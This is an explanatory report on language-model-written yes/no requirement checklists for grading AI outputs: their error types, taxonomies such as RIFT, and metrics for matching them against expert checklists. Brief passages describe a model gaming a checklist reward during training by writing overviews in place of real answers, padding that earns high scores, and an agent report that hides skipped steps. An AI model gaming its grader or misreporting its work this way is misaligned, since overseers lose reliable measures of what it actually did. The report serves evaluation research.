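# Errors in requirement checklists written by language models, and how they are measured

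## What is a model-written requirement checklist, and how is it used in grading?

A requirement checklist is a list of yes/no questions about a single task. A grader answers each question about the finished work, and the answers add up to a score. Teachers have long graded this way. In the last few years, researchers have begun using checklists to grade the output of language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and they increasingly have a language model write the checklist too.

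Requirement checklists are needed for grading work that has no single right answer, such as an essay, medical advice or a change to a large piece of software. A program can't check such work against a correct answer, as it can with a sum. People can grade it, but slowly and at some expense. A second language model is faster, but when different models are only asked to rate a text from 1 to 5 for a quality such as coherence, they give quite different ratings. In *CheckEval*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) attribute this to subjective criteria and graded scales. When they broke the criteria into yes/no questions, average agreement among the grading models rose by 0.45.

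Most papers call such a list a "rubric", a broader term from education. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for both sets of graded scales and lists of minimal yes/no propositions. This report covers only the yes/no lists and calls them "checklists", which is a plainer name. Each question on a checklist is an item. A model writes a generated checklist from the task instruction, while people with relevant knowledge write an expert checklist. The model that answers the items is the judge.

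### Four steps from instruction to score

A model-written requirement checklist is a list of yes/no items that a language model writes after reading the task instruction. To grade an output, a judge answers each item, and a fixed rule turns the answers into a score or a verdict.

The first two steps usually take a single prompt, which contains the instruction and asks for the list. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reprints such a prompt. Under its rules, a "yes" always means that the response met the requirement, the questions are specific and use the instruction's wording where possible, and most lists have between two and eight questions. The list should also be "comprehensive, but concise", meaning that it includes every criterion directly relevant to the instruction and only criteria that are very clearly relevant. These demands conflict, so a model will pad the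 list if it favors comprehensiveness and omit requirements if it favors concision.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) has a stricter definition, under which a response is acceptable if and only if the answer to every item is yes. This is a lot to ask of a list. If the list omits a requirement, a response can collect a yes on every item and still be unacceptable. If the list contains a requirement that the task never had, a perfectly good response can collect a no. (Recall and precision, the usual measures for comparing a generated checklist with an expert's, correspond roughly to these two failures.)

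In the third step, the judge can answer all the items at once or one at a time. The information given to the judge also varies. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge the response and a single item, without the task instruction, on the assumption that a well-written item needs no context. In *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, the judge gets every screenshot and every action along with the item.

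For the last step the general formula is a weighted average,

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $v_k$ is 1 if the judge answered yes to item $k$ and 0 if it answered no, and $w_k$ is the item's weight. (Some checklists also give negative weights to faults, and then only the positive weights count in the denominator.) With equal weights the score is simply the share of items that got a yes, the pass rate. Tkachenko and colleagues label each item critical, major or minor and weight the labels 5, 3 and 1. Take a checklist with one item of each sort and an output that fails only the critical one. Its pass rate is 2/3, its weighted score is 4/9, and under the strict rule that every item must pass, it fails. *Odysseys* reports both an average and the strict result. The choice matters for unfinished work, because, as *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) points out, partial credit can reward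 an incomplete response.

### TICK, and what came after it

TICK, which Cook and colleagues published in 2024, is the clearest early statement of the whole process. Yes/no grading already existed. CheckEval had turned general qualities such as fluency into questions, and InFoBench, a benchmark for instruction following, had used handwritten questions for 500 instructions. In TICK, a model writes a new checklist for each instruction. *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026), which presents a software library that reimplements ten published pipelines, describes TICK as the simplest design, with one call to a model, no reference answer, and the pass rate as the score. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) reports that TICK's prompt limits the list to between two and eight items. The prompt described above has the same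 limit and is probably TICK's own. Cook and colleagues also used the checklists to improve responses, by letting a model revise its answer over several rounds using the items it had failed.

Zhou and Tan tested their version of TICK on 100 pairs of responses for which the preferred response was already known. It scored the preferred response higher in 75 pairs, lower in 10, and the same in 15. That is a decent result, but the pairs came from a general benchmark in which many choices are easy. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) deliberately collected 1,147 hard pairs, in many of which the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confident. On these pairs, TICK with the model DeepSeek-v3.2 picked the right response 50.4% of the time, which is about chance. Furuhashi and colleagues also found the benefit inconsistent. When their judges compared two responses, grading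 without a checklist gave the worst results for six of eight judge models, but no single way of writing checklists was best across models and tasks.

Checklists were soon used to train models as well as measure them. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a reward for each, and shifts towards the kinds that earned more. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* used checklists to compute that reward. For each of 130,000 instructions, small models produced responses of varying quality, and a larger model then wrote a checklist of the ways a response could fail. A judge scored pairs of responses on each item, with help from a small program when code could check the item exactly, and the model being trained learned to prefer the higher-scoring response. Of the methods the researchers compared, only this one improved the model on all five of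 their benchmarks. In early runs, however, the model sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, evidently because an overview could satisfy the items. To fix this, the researchers added an item to every checklist asking whether the response addresses the request directly and suits its context.

More recent work applies checklists to agents, models that carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Each *Odysseys* task has between 3 and 12 model-written items, with an average of 6.1. *CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains tool-using agents on checklists that a model writes from records of existing sessions. The model works out what each turn should have achieved and gives every item a pass condition, a weight and a pointer to the evidence. The checklist is therefore presumably less likely to include a step that the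 recorded agent never took.

In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) have a model explore the code before it writes the checklist for a software task, reasoning that a list written from the problem description alone can miss the codebase's interfaces, constraints and conventions. The judge then sees the problem description, the checklist and the final code change, but not the record of how the agent produced that change, because earlier work had found that an agent's reasoning can sway a judge.

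### Why not have experts write the lists?

Researchers have language models write checklists mostly to save money and expert time. According to Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote the 48,562 checklist items for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations. ExpertLongBench, which covers long professional documents, took more than ten hours of expert time per task. Zhang and colleagues put the price of the model-written *CM2* checklists at about ten cents per session.

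The difference is greater in training, which requires many checklists. If experts spent ten hours on each, writing 130,000 would take 1.3 million hours. The true figure would be much lower, because most everyday instructions are far simpler than an ExpertLongBench task, but nearly everyone would still lack the resources to do it. Expert checklists are therefore found mainly in benchmarks, as the reference for judging generated ones.

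### A running example

Suppose a company tells a coding agent to upgrade the payments library to version 5, back up the database first, run the full test suite, report every failing test, and leave the public interface (the functions that other programs call) unchanged. The agent works for an hour and then writes a report. This task and the two checklists below are fictional.

An experienced engineer writes six items:

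- R1: The payments library is at version 5.
- R2: The agent backed up the database before the upgrade.
- R3: The agent ran the full test suite.
- R4: The agent reported every failing test.
- R5: The public interface is unchanged.
- R6: The report says which steps the agent did not do.

A language model, working from the instruction alone, writes eight:

- G1: The project uses version 5 of the payments library.
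- G2: The dependency file names version 5.
- G3: The agent ran tests and reported the failures.
- G4: The public interface is unchanged.
- G5: The code is clean.
- G6: The agent added a changelog entry.
- G7: No customer noticed any downtime.
- G8: Error handling is robust.

The generated checklist is longer and looks more thorough, but it omits R2 and R6. The instruction explicitly asks for the backup in R2. It doesn't state R6, which the engineer added because a report that doesn't mention an unfinished step is useless to whoever has to rely on it. Experts' lists often contain such implied requirements. In *RubricBench*, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a walking tour for elderly people, which needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if nobody asks for them. The generated list has other kinds of error too. G1 and G2 are nearly the same, and nobody could settle G7 by reading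 code.

A checklist may also leave out an item like R2 by design. The prompt in *DRACO* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, tells the model not to write items for basic requirements that nearly every competent run meets. Tkachenko and colleagues likewise want no items that any existing model would pass. This makes sense for ranking outputs, since an item that every output passes doesn't help rank them. But it works poorly for checking whether a particular run did everything it was told to do. If 99 agents in 100 back up the database, an item about the backup is of little use for ranking, but the company would still want to know which run skipped it.

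### Errors in the list and errors by the judge

Suppose the agent skips the backup but does everything on the generated checklist, which omits the backup requirement (R2). A judge that makes no mistakes will answer yes to all eight items, and the agent will get a perfect score. This is a list error, because the grade is wrong even though every answer is correct. If the checklist had included R2 and the judge had answered yes to it, that would be a judge error.

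Judge errors and omitted requirements call for different remedies. One can reduce judge errors by using a stronger judge or by asking the judge the same question many times. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, for example, averages 25 scores for each item. But scoring G1 to G8 25 times each would still not test the missing requirement about the backup. Omitted requirements are also harder to detect. A reader can catch a judge error by checking the recorded answer against the work, but an omitted requirement leaves no trace in the grading, and a judge that never sees the task instruction, like the one in *Rubricon*, cannot notice the gap.

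*RubricBench* separates the effect of the checklist from the effect of the judge by keeping the judge and the procedure fixed and changing only the checklist. DeepSeek-v3.2 chose the response that people preferred in 57.8% of pairs when it used checklists it had written itself, and in 84.9% when it used expert checklists. The checklists account for this difference, though it is probably larger than it would be in ordinary use because the pairs were picked for their difficulty. Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreements, about 15% of pairs, to preferences that are ambiguous in themselves and to judges that misapply a correct checklist. In one of their cases, the expert checklist required a complete, ready-to-use replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that one response failed to provide it but chose that response anyway for its better explanation.

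Checklist errors are not always easy to separate from judge errors. Two judges may well disagree about G5, "the code is clean", because the item is too vague, but this will look like unreliable judging in the data. *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026), a benchmark of long office and design tasks, reports a related result. On the same runs, judges reached an agreement of 0.60 with expert-written guidance and 0.46 with model-written checklists alone, on a scale (kappa) where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some apparent judge error may therefore come from the material the judge has to work with. A judge may also lack the evidence it needs. If it sees only the final change to the code, as in the setup of Raghavendra and colleagues, it cannot tell whether a backup came first, even when it is given R2.

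## What kinds of error do these checklists contain, and how common are they?

Researchers who examine generated checklists mostly describe five errors: omitted requirements, and items that are invented, duplicated, ambiguous or unverifiable. Bundled items and over-strict items are two further errors. People who write prompts for checklist generators already warn against many of these. One such prompt, reprinted in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026), includes an instruction to avoid "duplicate, overlapping, vague, compound, contradictory, or unverifiable criteria". The generated checklist for the payments upgrade contains all seven errors in its eight items.

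### The errors in the payments example

A requirement is omitted when no checklist item covers it, as with the backup in R2. An omission can also be partial. The company wanted the agent to run the full test suite and report every failing test, but G3 requires only that the agent "ran tests and reported the failures". An agent that ran a tenth of the suite would probably get a yes on G3.

An invented item is one that the task neither states nor implies, such as the changelog entry in G6. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) call these "phantom criteria" in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. For one web task, a model wrote items about ticket information, event links and Spotify addresses, none of which the user had requested. People can disagree about what a task implies, and a very literal reader could call even R6 invented.

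Duplicated items test the same requirement more than once. G1 and G2 both concern the library version, so an agent that never upgrades the library loses two points out of eight, while an agent that breaks the public interface loses one, even though nobody decided that the version matters twice as much. Items that aren't duplicates can also penalize the same mistake twice. Rosset and colleagues give the example of an item about identifying the right neighbourhood, followed by one about searching for hotels there. An agent that gets the neighbourhood wrong fails both. Their remedy is to grade each step on whether it was reasonable given what the agent knew at the time.

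An ambiguous item is worded so loosely that two competent judges could answer it differently. G5 ("the code is clean") and G8 ("error handling is robust") are ambiguous.

An item can be clear but unverifiable, meaning that the judge can't settle it from the evidence it has. G7, about customers noticing downtime, is one example. R2 is another, unless the judge has a log of the agent's commands. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected human-validated items from existing benchmarks and removed about 6% as ambiguous or unverifiable. Some of the removed items required the "most up-to-date" information without fixing a date or a source.

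A bundled item tests several requirements, whereas an atomic item tests one. G3 bundles running the tests with reporting the failures. If the agent ran the tests but concealed the failures, neither "yes" nor "no" records both facts. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) treat two forms of bundle separately. An "all of the following" item gives no credit if any part is missing, while an "at least one of the following" item gives full credit for any one part. They acknowledge that the author of the list may have wanted either form.

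Over-strict items check a real requirement but accept only some of the ways to meet it. G2 is over-strict as well as a near-duplicate. If the project keeps its own copy of the payments library, the agent could upgrade that copy to version 5 without touching the dependency file, and it would fail G2. *RubricBench*, by Zhang and colleagues, describes a request that should have been refused. The judge, working from a generated checklist, penalized the refusal for "missing code" and rewarded a response with a made-up solution.

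A single item can have more than one fault. *ExpertLongBench* (2025) reports that a model-written checklist for a legal summary included an item on whether a legal expert or peer had reviewed the summary. The item is invented, because nobody had asked for a review, and unverifiable, because the text of a summary can't show whether one took place.

### RIFT: eight ways for a checklist to fail

The most detailed catalogue of these faults is RIFT, the Rubric Failure Mode Taxonomy. Qi, Dickens and colleagues published the first version in April 2026, with eight failure modes. (A revision by Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, has nine.)

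Three annotators labelled 85 checklists from five sources over four rounds and noted problems that the current labels didn't capture. A language model, GPT-5.2, read these criticisms in batches and proposed changes to the taxonomy, which a panel of experts then reviewed. The model's prompt told it to aim for seven to ten categories, to ensure that a person could tell any two apart in under 30 seconds, and to merge any two that were 80% similar. Some of the resulting categories are broad because the prompt strongly encouraged merging.

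Three of the eight modes make grading unreliable:

- Subjective: the item depends on a word like "clear" or "professional" and gives no example or rule to pin it down.
- Non-atomic: the item bundles requirements without a rule for partial credit.
- Ungrounded: the wording is clear, but the judge lacks what it needs to check the claim. An example is "totals are correct" for thirty invoices, with no totals supplied.

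Two modes concern whether the list tests the right things:

- Misaligned or rigid: the list grades a different task or imposes needless restrictions, such as five academic citations in a haiku about winter.
- Missing criteria: the instruction implies a checkable requirement and no item covers it. A list for a 200-word email with a subject line might grade only tone and grammar.

The other three make the score less useful:

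- Redundant: several items reward the same property, for instance "clear writing", "clarity of prose" and "easy to understand".
- Hackable: padding earns a high score, as when a list awards points for ten pros and ten cons without checking that any are relevant.
- Low signal: good and bad responses score about the same, because the items are generic or too easy.

Dixit and Hosseini group the modes differently. Four are defects of single items, which can be subjective, non-atomic, ungrounded or misaligned/rigid. The other four can be found only by reading the whole list.

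RIFT also has rules for borderline cases that affect the counts. If a list mentions a requirement vaguely, the annotator marks it as subjective, not missing, so G3's partial omissions might never be counted as omissions. Two items are not redundant merely because one depends on the other. "Valid JSON" and "has the required keys" count as separate checks, although a response that fails the first will usually fail the second. Under this rule, the dependent hotel items that worried Rosset and colleagues would probably not be marked redundant.

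Qi and colleagues report that their annotators agreed in 87% of pairwise comparisons, with a mean kappa of 0.64, which is respectable for judgments of this kind. However, the kappas they list for the eight error modes average 0.68. The lowest kappa, 0.54, was for non-atomic items, and the lowest raw agreement, 80%, was for misaligned or rigid ones. These figures are consistent with a final round of only about ten checklists. With three annotators and ten checklists, 80% agreement means that the annotators split on three checklists, so one changed label could change how the modes rank on agreement.

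People struggle to agree on whether a checklist item bundles several requirements, because nearly any requirement can be divided further and someone has to decide where to stop. Models have the same difficulty. In MentalHealthBench, a set of expert checklists for conversations about mental health, 12% of items use the wording "at least one of" or "all of the following". The two model judges that Dixit and Hosseini tried on it marked only about 6% of those items as non-atomic.

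### The same errors under other names

*Soft-SVeRL*, which uses checklists as training rewards, lists fewer kinds of error: under-decomposition, over-decomposition, spurious criteria and missing constraints. Its example is an instruction to write exactly three bullet points about Paris without using the word "travel". A good checklist has one item for the number of bullets, one for the subject and one for the forbidden word. The item "Is the response engaging?" is spurious, because the instruction doesn't ask for that, and it is also ambiguous.

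The example of under-decomposition is "Does the response mention Paris and use three bullet points?" This item combines two requirements and weakens both. It changes "about Paris" to "mention Paris", so three bullets about London would pass if one of them named Paris, and it drops the word "exactly". *Soft-SVeRL* gives no example of over-decomposition, but the term presumably means splitting one requirement into several items. For example, a checklist might have a separate item for whether each of the three bullets is about Paris, which would make the subject count three times as much as the forbidden word.

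*Soft-SVeRL* has no term for ambiguous or unverifiable items, probably because its training instructions contain constraints that a program can check, such as lengths and keywords, which are less likely to have either fault.

The names correspond roughly as follows.

| Error | RIFT, first version | *Soft-SVeRL* | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted requirement | Missing criteria | Missing constraint | Omission |
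| Invented item | Misaligned or rigid | Spurious criterion | Phantom, hallucinated or unsuitable item |
| Duplicated item | Redundant | Over-decomposition, in part | Overlapping item |
| Ambiguous item | Subjective | None | Vague item |
| Unverifiable item | Ungrounded | None | None |
| Bundled item | Non-atomic | Under-decomposition | Compound item |
| Over-strict item | Misaligned or rigid | None | Rigid item |
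| None | Hackable, low signal | None | None |

The "misaligned or rigid" row covers both invented and over-strict items, so we can't tell from its count whether a list added requirements or made real ones too strict. The revised RIFT separates misaligned from rigid.

Some of the errors described fit more than one row of the table. *ExpertLongBench* compared generated checklists with expert ones for three tasks and criticized the generated ones for, among other things, a lack of granularity. For a clinical note, a model wrote a single item on whether the assessment reflected the patient's current condition. That item is bundled, because an assessment has many parts, and also ambiguous, because it doesn't specify which parts have to be right.

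### How common is each error?

The percentages below come from Qi and colleagues, who counted the RIFT modes in human-written and generated checklists. The counts in brackets are reconstructed from the smallest sample sizes that fit every percentage, 19 human-written checklists and 30 generated ones.

| Fault | Human-written lists | Generated lists |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | 52.6% (10) | 86.7% (26) |
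| Non-atomic | 26.3% (5) | 60.0% (18) |
| Ungrounded | 42.1% (8) | 46.7% (14) |
| Misaligned or rigid | 63.2% (12) | 20.0% (6) |
| Missing criteria | 47.4% (9) | 36.7% (11) |
| Redundant | 26.3% (5) | 23.3% (7) |

The table gives the share of lists with at least one such fault, so 60.0% means that six lists in ten contained at least one bundled item, not that six items in ten were bundled. Longer lists can therefore look worse even if their individual items are no worse. If one item in ten is bundled, and faults occur independently, a list of 5 items has a 41% chance of containing a bundle and a list of 13 has a 75% chance. Zhang and colleagues found two generators whose lists average more than 13 items.

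The samples are also small. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives the probability of a gap at least this large if both groups had the same rate. On the reconstructed counts, that probability is about 0.005 for misaligned or rigid items, 0.02 for subjective items and 0.04 for non-atomic items. The gaps for ungrounded, missing and redundant items are well within chance. Testing eight modes raises the odds of a false positive, so a cautious reader would divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by eight, which gives about 0.006. Only the gap for misaligned or rigid items meets that threshold. The evidence that models write more subjective and non-atomic items is therefore only suggestive, and the table supports no conclusion about which group omits more.

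The remaining difference is hard to interpret because the human-written and generated lists came from different datasets, so it may reflect the tasks rather than who wrote the lists. Zhang and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *RubricBench*, where people and models wrote checklists for the same instructions, and they found a difference in the opposite direction. They rated each item for how rigid it was and how necessary it was to the instruction. Of the generated items, 12.8% received the most rigid grade, compared with 7.7% of the human-written ones, and 17.9% received the least necessary grade, compared with 10.1%. This suggests that models write moderately more over-strict and unneeded items than people do.

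RIFT's annotators may have found the reverse because the datasets differ, or because experts add implied requirements like R6, which an annotator who sees only the instruction may consider unjustified. Results from medical checklists fit the second explanation but don't prove it. Dixit and Hosseini had GPT-5.4 apply RIFT to HealthBench Professional, which has 1,135 physician-written items for 525 conversations. The model marked 65.4% of the items as misaligned or rigid, 40.7% as subjective, 29.6% as non-atomic and 23.3% as ungrounded. These are shares of items, so they are not comparable with the table above.

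These rates also depend heavily on which model does the labelling. Across five models, the share of items labelled non-atomic ranged from 11.4% to 29.6%. Pairs of models agreed poorly on which items or lists were faulty, with an average kappa between 0.08 and 0.30 depending on the type of error. When the five models' labels were combined by majority vote, the share of items labelled misaligned or rigid fell to 55.9%, and the share labelled non-atomic fell to 11.3%.

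The measured rate of omissions depends on what counts as missing. The five-model majority found a missing criterion in the lists for 89.1% of the HealthBench Professional conversations, while RIFT's annotators found one in 47.4% of the human-written lists they read. The medical lists average barely two items each, so they can easily leave something out, and a model may count more things as implied than a person would. RIFT's annotators looked for requirements they could derive from the instruction, so their count excludes those that only a specialist would think of. The 36.7% for generated lists therefore probably underestimates how many omit something an expert would want. In a chemistry example from *ExpertLongBench*, a generated checklist had seven items to the experts' six but left out the conjugate acid and the conjugate base.

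## How is a generated checklist compared with an expert's?

Most studies compare the two checklists item by item. For each pair made of one expert item and one generated item, a person or a language model decides whether both test the same requirement. An expert item without a partner counts as an omission, and a generated item without a partner counts as unmatched. (Researchers can also skip the pairing and compare the scores that the two checklists give to the same outputs.)

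Researchers use standard arithmetic to compare the two checklists, but they define "the same requirement" in different ways. The definition can affect the result more than which model wrote the checklist.

### From matches to recall, precision and F1

Say the expert checklist has $M$ items and the generated one has $K$. Let $H$ be the number of expert items that match at least one generated item, and let $U$ be the number of generated items that match no expert item. Then

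$$\text{recall} = \frac{H}{M} \qquad \text{unmatched rate} = \frac{U}{K} \qquad \text{precision} = 1 - \frac{U}{K}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Omissions reduce recall, and items that the experts didn't write reduce precision. *RubricBench* (Zhang et al.) uses these formulas but calls the unmatched rate the "hallucination rate". That name is somewhat misleading, since an unmatched item may be a valid requirement that the experts left out.

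F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it stays close to the lower of the two. If a checklist's only item matches one of six expert items, its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/6. The ordinary average is 0.58, but F1 is 0.29. F1 weights precision and recall equally, which doesn't suit every purpose. For example, a company that wants to know whether an agent skipped the backup should care more about recall.

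A study with many tasks also has to decide whether to average before or after computing F1. For OpenRubric, one of the checklist generators in *RubricBench*, average recall is 47.5% and average precision is 27.4%. Those averages give an F1 of 34.8%, but Zhang and colleagues report 31.5%, probably because they computed F1 for each task before averaging.

### The matching rule in *RubricBench*

Zhang and colleagues split both checklists into flat lists at line breaks and drop empty lines. They call the results atomic items, but a single line that bundles several requirements isn't split further. They then give a matching model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, one generated item at a time, along with all the expert items but not the task instruction. The model outputs whether the generated item is equivalent to any expert item and, if so, which one.

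A generated item matches an expert item only if it tests exactly the same constraint and isn't much broader or vaguer. For example, an item about whether an explanation is good doesn't match one about whether it mentions a particular concept. The prompt defines two items as equivalent if they would accept and reject the same responses in practice. It also forbids adding up partial overlaps, so a generated item that covers half of one expert item and half of another matches neither.

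The prompt tells the matching model to reject a match between an item about relevance and an expert item about completeness, "unless the correct Gold Rule is missing" (the gold rules are the expert items). Read literally, this exception allows a generated item with no true counterpart to be matched to a related requirement, when it should count as unmatched. If the model ever applied the exception, it made the generated checklists look better than they were.

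### The payments example under three rules

The two payments checklists show how much the number of matches depends on the matching rule. Under a loose rule, two items match if they concern the same requirement, even if one is vaguer or stricter than the other. G1 and G2 both match R1 (the library version), G3 matches both R3 and R4 (running the tests and reporting the failures), and G4 matches R5 (the public interface). So four of the six expert items and four of the eight generated items have a match.

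Suppose the rule is equally loose but allows each item only one partner. R1 can then pair with G1 or G2 but not both, and G3 with R3 or R4 but not both, so only three pairs remain.

A rule that requires equivalence, like the one in *RubricBench*, leaves two matches. G3 doesn't match R3 because it doesn't require the full test suite, and it doesn't match R4 because it asks about running the tests as well as reporting the failures. G2 doesn't match R1 because it is too strict for a project that keeps its own copy of the library.

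| Matching rule | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose, several partners allowed | 4/6 | 4/8 | 0.57 |
| Loose, one partner each | 3/6 | 3/8 | 0.43 |
| Equivalent items only | 2/6 | 2/8 | 0.29 |

The checklists are identical in all three rows, yet F1 in the first is twice what it is in the last.

Each rule has a weakness. Allowing several partners gives high scores to items that bundle requirements together. The item "The agent did everything the instruction asked" would match R1 to R5, so a checklist containing only this item would have a recall of 5/6, a precision of 1 and an F1 of 0.91, although it would give a judge almost no help. The one-partner rule prevents this, but it records either R3 or R4 as missing even though G3 at least touches on both. Equivalence is the best guide to whether the generated item would catch the same failures, but it requires fine judgment. G2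 and R1 give the same answer for every project that manages its libraries in the usual way, so a matching model could reasonably call them equivalent in practice, and precision would then be 3/8.

A study can at least show how much its scores depend on letting an item match more than one other item. *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of model-written peer reviews, reports the mean number of generated comments matched to each human comment, and the reverse, alongside recall and precision. Under the loose rule, the payments checklists have five links between four expert items and four generated items, so both means are 1.25 if we count only items with a match. When the means are above 1, allowing each item only one match would probably lower the scores.

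Another approach is to have a model compare the two lists as a whole. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) infer checklists from reviewers' comments on drafts. A model reads the inferred checklist and a reference checklist, then scores recall and precision from 0 to 10. This avoids having to choose a rule for pairing requirements, but a recall score of 7 is hard to check because it doesn't identify the missing requirements.

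### Graded similarity and thresholds

Instead of a yes or no for each pair, a matching model can give a similarity score. Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, had a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, read one expert item and one generated item at a time and return a whole number from 0 (unrelated) to 9 (same meaning). The payments example would take 48 such comparisons. Dividing the score by 9 gives a similarity $s$ between 0 and 1. If the expert items are $r_1, \dots, r_M$ and the generated items are $g_1, \dots, g_K$, the graded measures are

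$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \max_k s(r_j, g_k) \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_j s(g_k, r_j)$$

Each item keeps only the score of its closest counterpart, and F1 combines the two averages as before. To count errors, Dhole and Agichtein set a threshold $t$:

$$\text{Missed@}t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_k s(r_j, g_k) < t\right]$$

$$\text{Hallucinations@}t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_j s(g_k, r_j) < t\right]$$

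The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. Missed@$t$ is therefore the share of expert items whose best score falls below the threshold, and Hallucinations@$t$ is the same share for generated items. (Redundancy@$t$ applies a threshold to pairs of generated items.)

Suppose the best scores for the expert items in the payments example are 9 for R1 and R5, 6 for R3 and R4, 3 for R6, and 2 for R2. For the generated items, they are 9 for G1 and G4, 6 for G2 and G3, 2 for G8, and 1 for G5, G6 and G7. These numbers are fictional, like the checklists. Graded recall is 35/54 (0.65), graded precision is 35/72 (0.49), and F1 is 0.56.

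Choosing a threshold is another way to set how strict the matching is. With a threshold of 0.5, an item needs a score of at least 5 to count as matched. Missed@0.5 is then 2/6 and Hallucinations@0.5 is 4/8, the same as under the loose rule. With a threshold of 0.7, an item needs at least 7, and the two rates rise to 4/6 and 6/8, the same as under the equivalence rule.

The published figures are just as sensitive to the threshold. For checklists that a model wrote without seeing any examples, Dhole and Agichtein report that Hallucinations@$t$ rose from 8.7% at a threshold of 0.1 to 55.7% at 0.2. They don't name the similarity measure, but these thresholds make more sense for a measure of shared words, on which the same checklists averaged about 0.2, than for the 0-to-9 score. A similarity below 0.2 would mean a score of 0 or 1 out of 9. If 55.7% of the generated items scored that low, graded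 precision could not exceed about 0.5 even if all the others scored 9, and Missed@0.2, at 56.4%, would limit recall in the same way. Yet the graded F1 for these checklists was 0.47 on one set of questions and 0.52 on another, so the 0-to-9 score probably wasn't the measure used. The 55.7% may therefore mean only that just over half of the generated items share few words with any expert item.

### How far the matching prompt moves F1

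Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, tested several definitions of a match on the same data. Three models wrote checklists for 105 medical conversations from HealthBench, and the researchers compared the results with the physicians' checklists. Using the 0-to-9 score from *RubricRAG*, they found an F1 of about 0.5. They also gave a matching model the conversation and both complete checklists, and asked it for yes/no matches under three definitions:

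- The two items measure the same thing, so that knowing the answer to one makes the answer to the other very likely.
- Editing a response to satisfy the generated item would also make it satisfy the expert item.
- Every response that satisfies the generated item necessarily satisfies the expert item.

Under the third definition, logical entailment, F1 was as low as 0.1. Part of the drop from 0.5 occurs because entailment, unlike the 0-to-9 score, gives no partial credit. Even so, the 0.4 drop is about ten times the largest gap between the three models on the graded measure (0.04).

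The definitions also differ in which items they count as matches. The first definition counts opposites. An item requiring the payments library to stay at version 4 would match R1, because a yes to either item means a no to the other. This is reasonable for checking whether two checklists cover the same topics, but a judge using the version 4 item would reward the wrong outcome. (HealthBench has many items that describe faults, and Skalnes and colleagues reworded these as positive requirements before matching.) Entailment rules out the version 4 match and the match between G3 and R3, but it accepts items that are too strict. "The agent ran the full test suite twice" entails R3, although it would fail an agent that ran the suite once, as instructed. Like the loose rule, entailment also lets one bundled item match several requirements, since "the agent did everything the instruction asked"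 entails R1 to R5.

The individual similarity scores show what makes up an F1 of about 0.5. The table gives the share of generated items whose closest expert item reached a given score. It includes only items that the graded response satisfied.

| Lowest score that counts as a match | Qwen3.8-27B | Deepseek-V4-Flash | Opus-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 98% | 93% |
| 3 | 75% | 81% | 69% |
| 5 | 46% | 53% | 41% |
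| 7 | 26% | 29% | 22% |
| 9 | 4% | 5% | 3% |

Nearly every generated item resembles some expert item a little, but almost none has an exact counterpart. The F1 of about 0.5 therefore comes mostly from partial resemblance, not from half the items matching well. The share of these Opus-5 items counted as matching an expert item falls from 69% with a cutoff of 3 to 22% with a cutoff of 7.

However, the three models are in the same order in every row, so a comparison between models may remain valid even when a change of cutoff makes the absolute figures meaningless. For items that the response had failed, the shares are generally lower, and the order of Qwen3.8-27B and Opus-5 depends on the cutoff.

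### Why not compare the wording?

Comparing the wording of checklist items takes less computation than asking a language model about every pair, and it produces the same result each time. According to Skalnes and colleagues, Cook and colleagues compared the checklists from TICK with handwritten ones by counting shared words and phrases. A later study of checklists for reproducing experiments deliberately used embeddings instead of a language model. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with related meanings have similar embeddings. The study counted two items as a match if the similarity of their embeddings was above 0.7.

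Two items can share nearly all their words and still state different requirements. R1 reads "The payments library is at version 5". A generated item that read "The payments library is at version 4" would share six of its seven words with R1 and score 0.86 on ROUGE-1, a common measure of shared words. G1, "The project uses version 5 of the payments library", tests the same requirement as R1 but scores 0.63, lower than the wrong item. A medical checklist that named the right drug but the wrong dose would also get a misleadingly high score.

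Embeddings handle synonyms better, but they have a similar weakness. Most of the words in an item establish its topic, while the required value may be a single number and a prohibition may be the single word "not". Two items that require different versions of the payments library are therefore likely to have similar embeddings. Yoshida and colleagues note that reviewers' comments can be close in wording or embedding but differ in the concern they raise or in how specific they are, so they used a language model to compare comments.

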